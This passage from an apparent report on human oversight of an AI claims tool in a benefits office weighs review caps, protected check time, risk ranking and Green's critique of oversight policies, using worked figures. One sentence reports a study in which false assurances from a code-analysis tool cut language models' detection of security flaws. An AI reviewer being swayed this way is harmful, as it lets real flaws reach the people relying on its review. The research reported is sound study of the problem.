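If work keeps growing faster than the staff, hiring only postpones the problem. In Naito's model, a team of fixed size that can handle s times its present workload becomes overloaded after ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where g is the workload's annual growth rate. At 30% growth, doubling the team's capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years.

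Naito instead proposes capping the work that enters review. An institution would use features it can count, such as pages, to estimate the effort each submission needs, and would make submissions above the cap wait. Under assumed growth rates, the cap postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. The proposal is theoretical and meant for patent offices, courts and journals, where outsiders can use AI to submit ever more material. Naito acknowledges its ethical drawbacks, including delays and unequal burdens.

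A benefits office could hardly cap new claims this way, because 612 people a day would join a growing queue for money they need. But it can cap work it creates itself. If its tool flags claims for fraud checks, the office can limit the flags to the number staff can examine properly, without delaying anyone's benefit.

Protected review time can also stop a surge in claims from displacing checks. On a 900-claim day, each caseworker spends 210 minutes on full checks beyond the time needed for glances. If the office reserves those minutes and 1,200 claims arrive, 300 have to wait. Without the reserved time, caseworkers could clear all 1,200, but full checks would fall from 194 to 148. Protected time therefore replaces some hidden errors with a backlog that managers can see. It works only if throughput targets allow for it, because otherwise staff will skip checks to meet the target.

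A tool may also save less time than it appears to. According to Bartolucci and Vivo, AI can relieve an overloaded team only if it handles a large enough share of the tasks and if review and later corrections together take less time than doing the work by hand. Suppose every error that a glance missed led to an hour of appeal work. Each glance would then take an average of 5.6 minutes, including the appeals, and 900 glances would take 5,040 minutes, more than the office has in a day. The office keeps up partly because most people who receive wrong decisions never appeal.

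### Aiming the same 194 checks

Without more staff, the office can still choose which claims to check. Instead of leaving caseworkers to pick out doubtful claims at a glance, it could rank claims by risk, using the error rates that its blind re-reviews have found for different kinds of documents. The result depends on how many of the 54 errors are among the 194 claims it chooses:

| How the office chooses | Share of the tool's errors covered | Errors corrected | Errors left |
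|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 22% | 9 | 45 |
| Weak risk ranking | 40% | 17 | 37 |
| Good risk ranking | 70% | 30 | 24 |
| Perfect risk ranking | 100% | 43 | 11 |
| Misleading risk ranking | 10% | 4 | 50 |

A good ranking could more than triple the number of corrected errors without extra checking time, but it requires something that predicts errors before anyone opens the file. For the claims the office selects to contain 70% of the errors, the tool would have to be wrong on about 19% of them and only 2% of the rest. Document types may predict errors that well if a few known faults cause most errors.

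A ranking based on past errors will also miss new kinds of error. When payroll firms introduce a new payslip layout, the affected claims may start in the low-risk group and get no full checks. The office therefore has to keep re-reviewing some claims at random to update its ranking. It also has to consider the harm an error would cause, since a small chance of wrongly refusing someone's rent money may deserve a check more than a larger chance of a £5 overpayment.

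### When human review cannot do what policy asks

All of these remedies assume that a person can usefully review the tool's advice. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and argued that this assumption is mostly wrong. People struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions, so they follow bad ones and override good ones. US judges, for example, often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing. Like Bainbridge, Green doubts that staff can check a system adopted because it outperforms them. Green also argues that explanations and training do not solve the problem.

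Green also objects that a promise of human review makes a poor system seem safe and shifts blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed careless investigators. But the department's leaders had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that staff can oversee it effectively. The public would then have to approve its use.

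Green acknowledges, however, that call screeners in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores. Advice also improves people's decisions on average. Under time pressure, participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study scored 51% without advice and 74% when they saw the advice first. The AI alone scored about 70%. In Almog's experiment, when workers' reliance on the advice was private, their accuracy rose from 55% before the advice to 79% after it, and every worker improved.

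However, these gains support using the tool more than they support having people review its advice. Almog's AI system scored 85% on its own, and only about a quarter of the workers whose reliance on it was private did better. People add more when they have information the tool lacks, as a caseworker might after a phone call with the claimant. In the benefits office on a 900-claim day, the tool alone would get 94% of claims right, and a full day's work by 12 caseworkers would raise this only to 95%.

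The office could stop using the tool. Green recommends relying on people alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If deciding a claim without the tool takes 15 minutes, the office would again need 38 caseworkers, and they would make mistakes of their own.

Another option is to automate decisions openly and give people strong rights of appeal. Green accepts decisions that are mainly automated when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, but objects that appeals rely on the harmed person to act. A strong right of appeal would require at least a letter stating which facts the tool relied on and a simple way to dispute them. Replacing the human reviewer with an AI reviewer would not easily solve the problem, since Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that false assurances from a code-analysis tool reduced language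 models' detection of real security flaws by up to 19 percentage points.

The office could also accept the tool's approvals automatically and reserve human review for refusals. Suppose the tool recommends refusing 200 of the 900 claims, and about 5.4 of those refusals are wrong. Fully checking all 200 takes 3,000 minutes. If caseworkers don't glance at every approval, they have time left to fully check 88 approvals.

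| Arrangement at 900 claims a day | Wrong refusals left | All errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 12 caseworkers, 194 random full checks | 4.5 | 45 |
| Full automation, 5% of wrongly refused people appeal | 5.2 | 54 |
| 12 caseworkers, full checks on all refusals and 88 approvals | 1.1 | 45 |
| 38 caseworkers, full checks on every claim | 1.1 | 11 |

Reviewing every refusal lets the office's existing staff protect people from wrongly losing a benefit as well as 38 caseworkers would. The total number of errors is almost the same as with random checking, because more wrong approvals get through. Wrong approvals can also hurt claimants if the office demands the money back after they have spent it.
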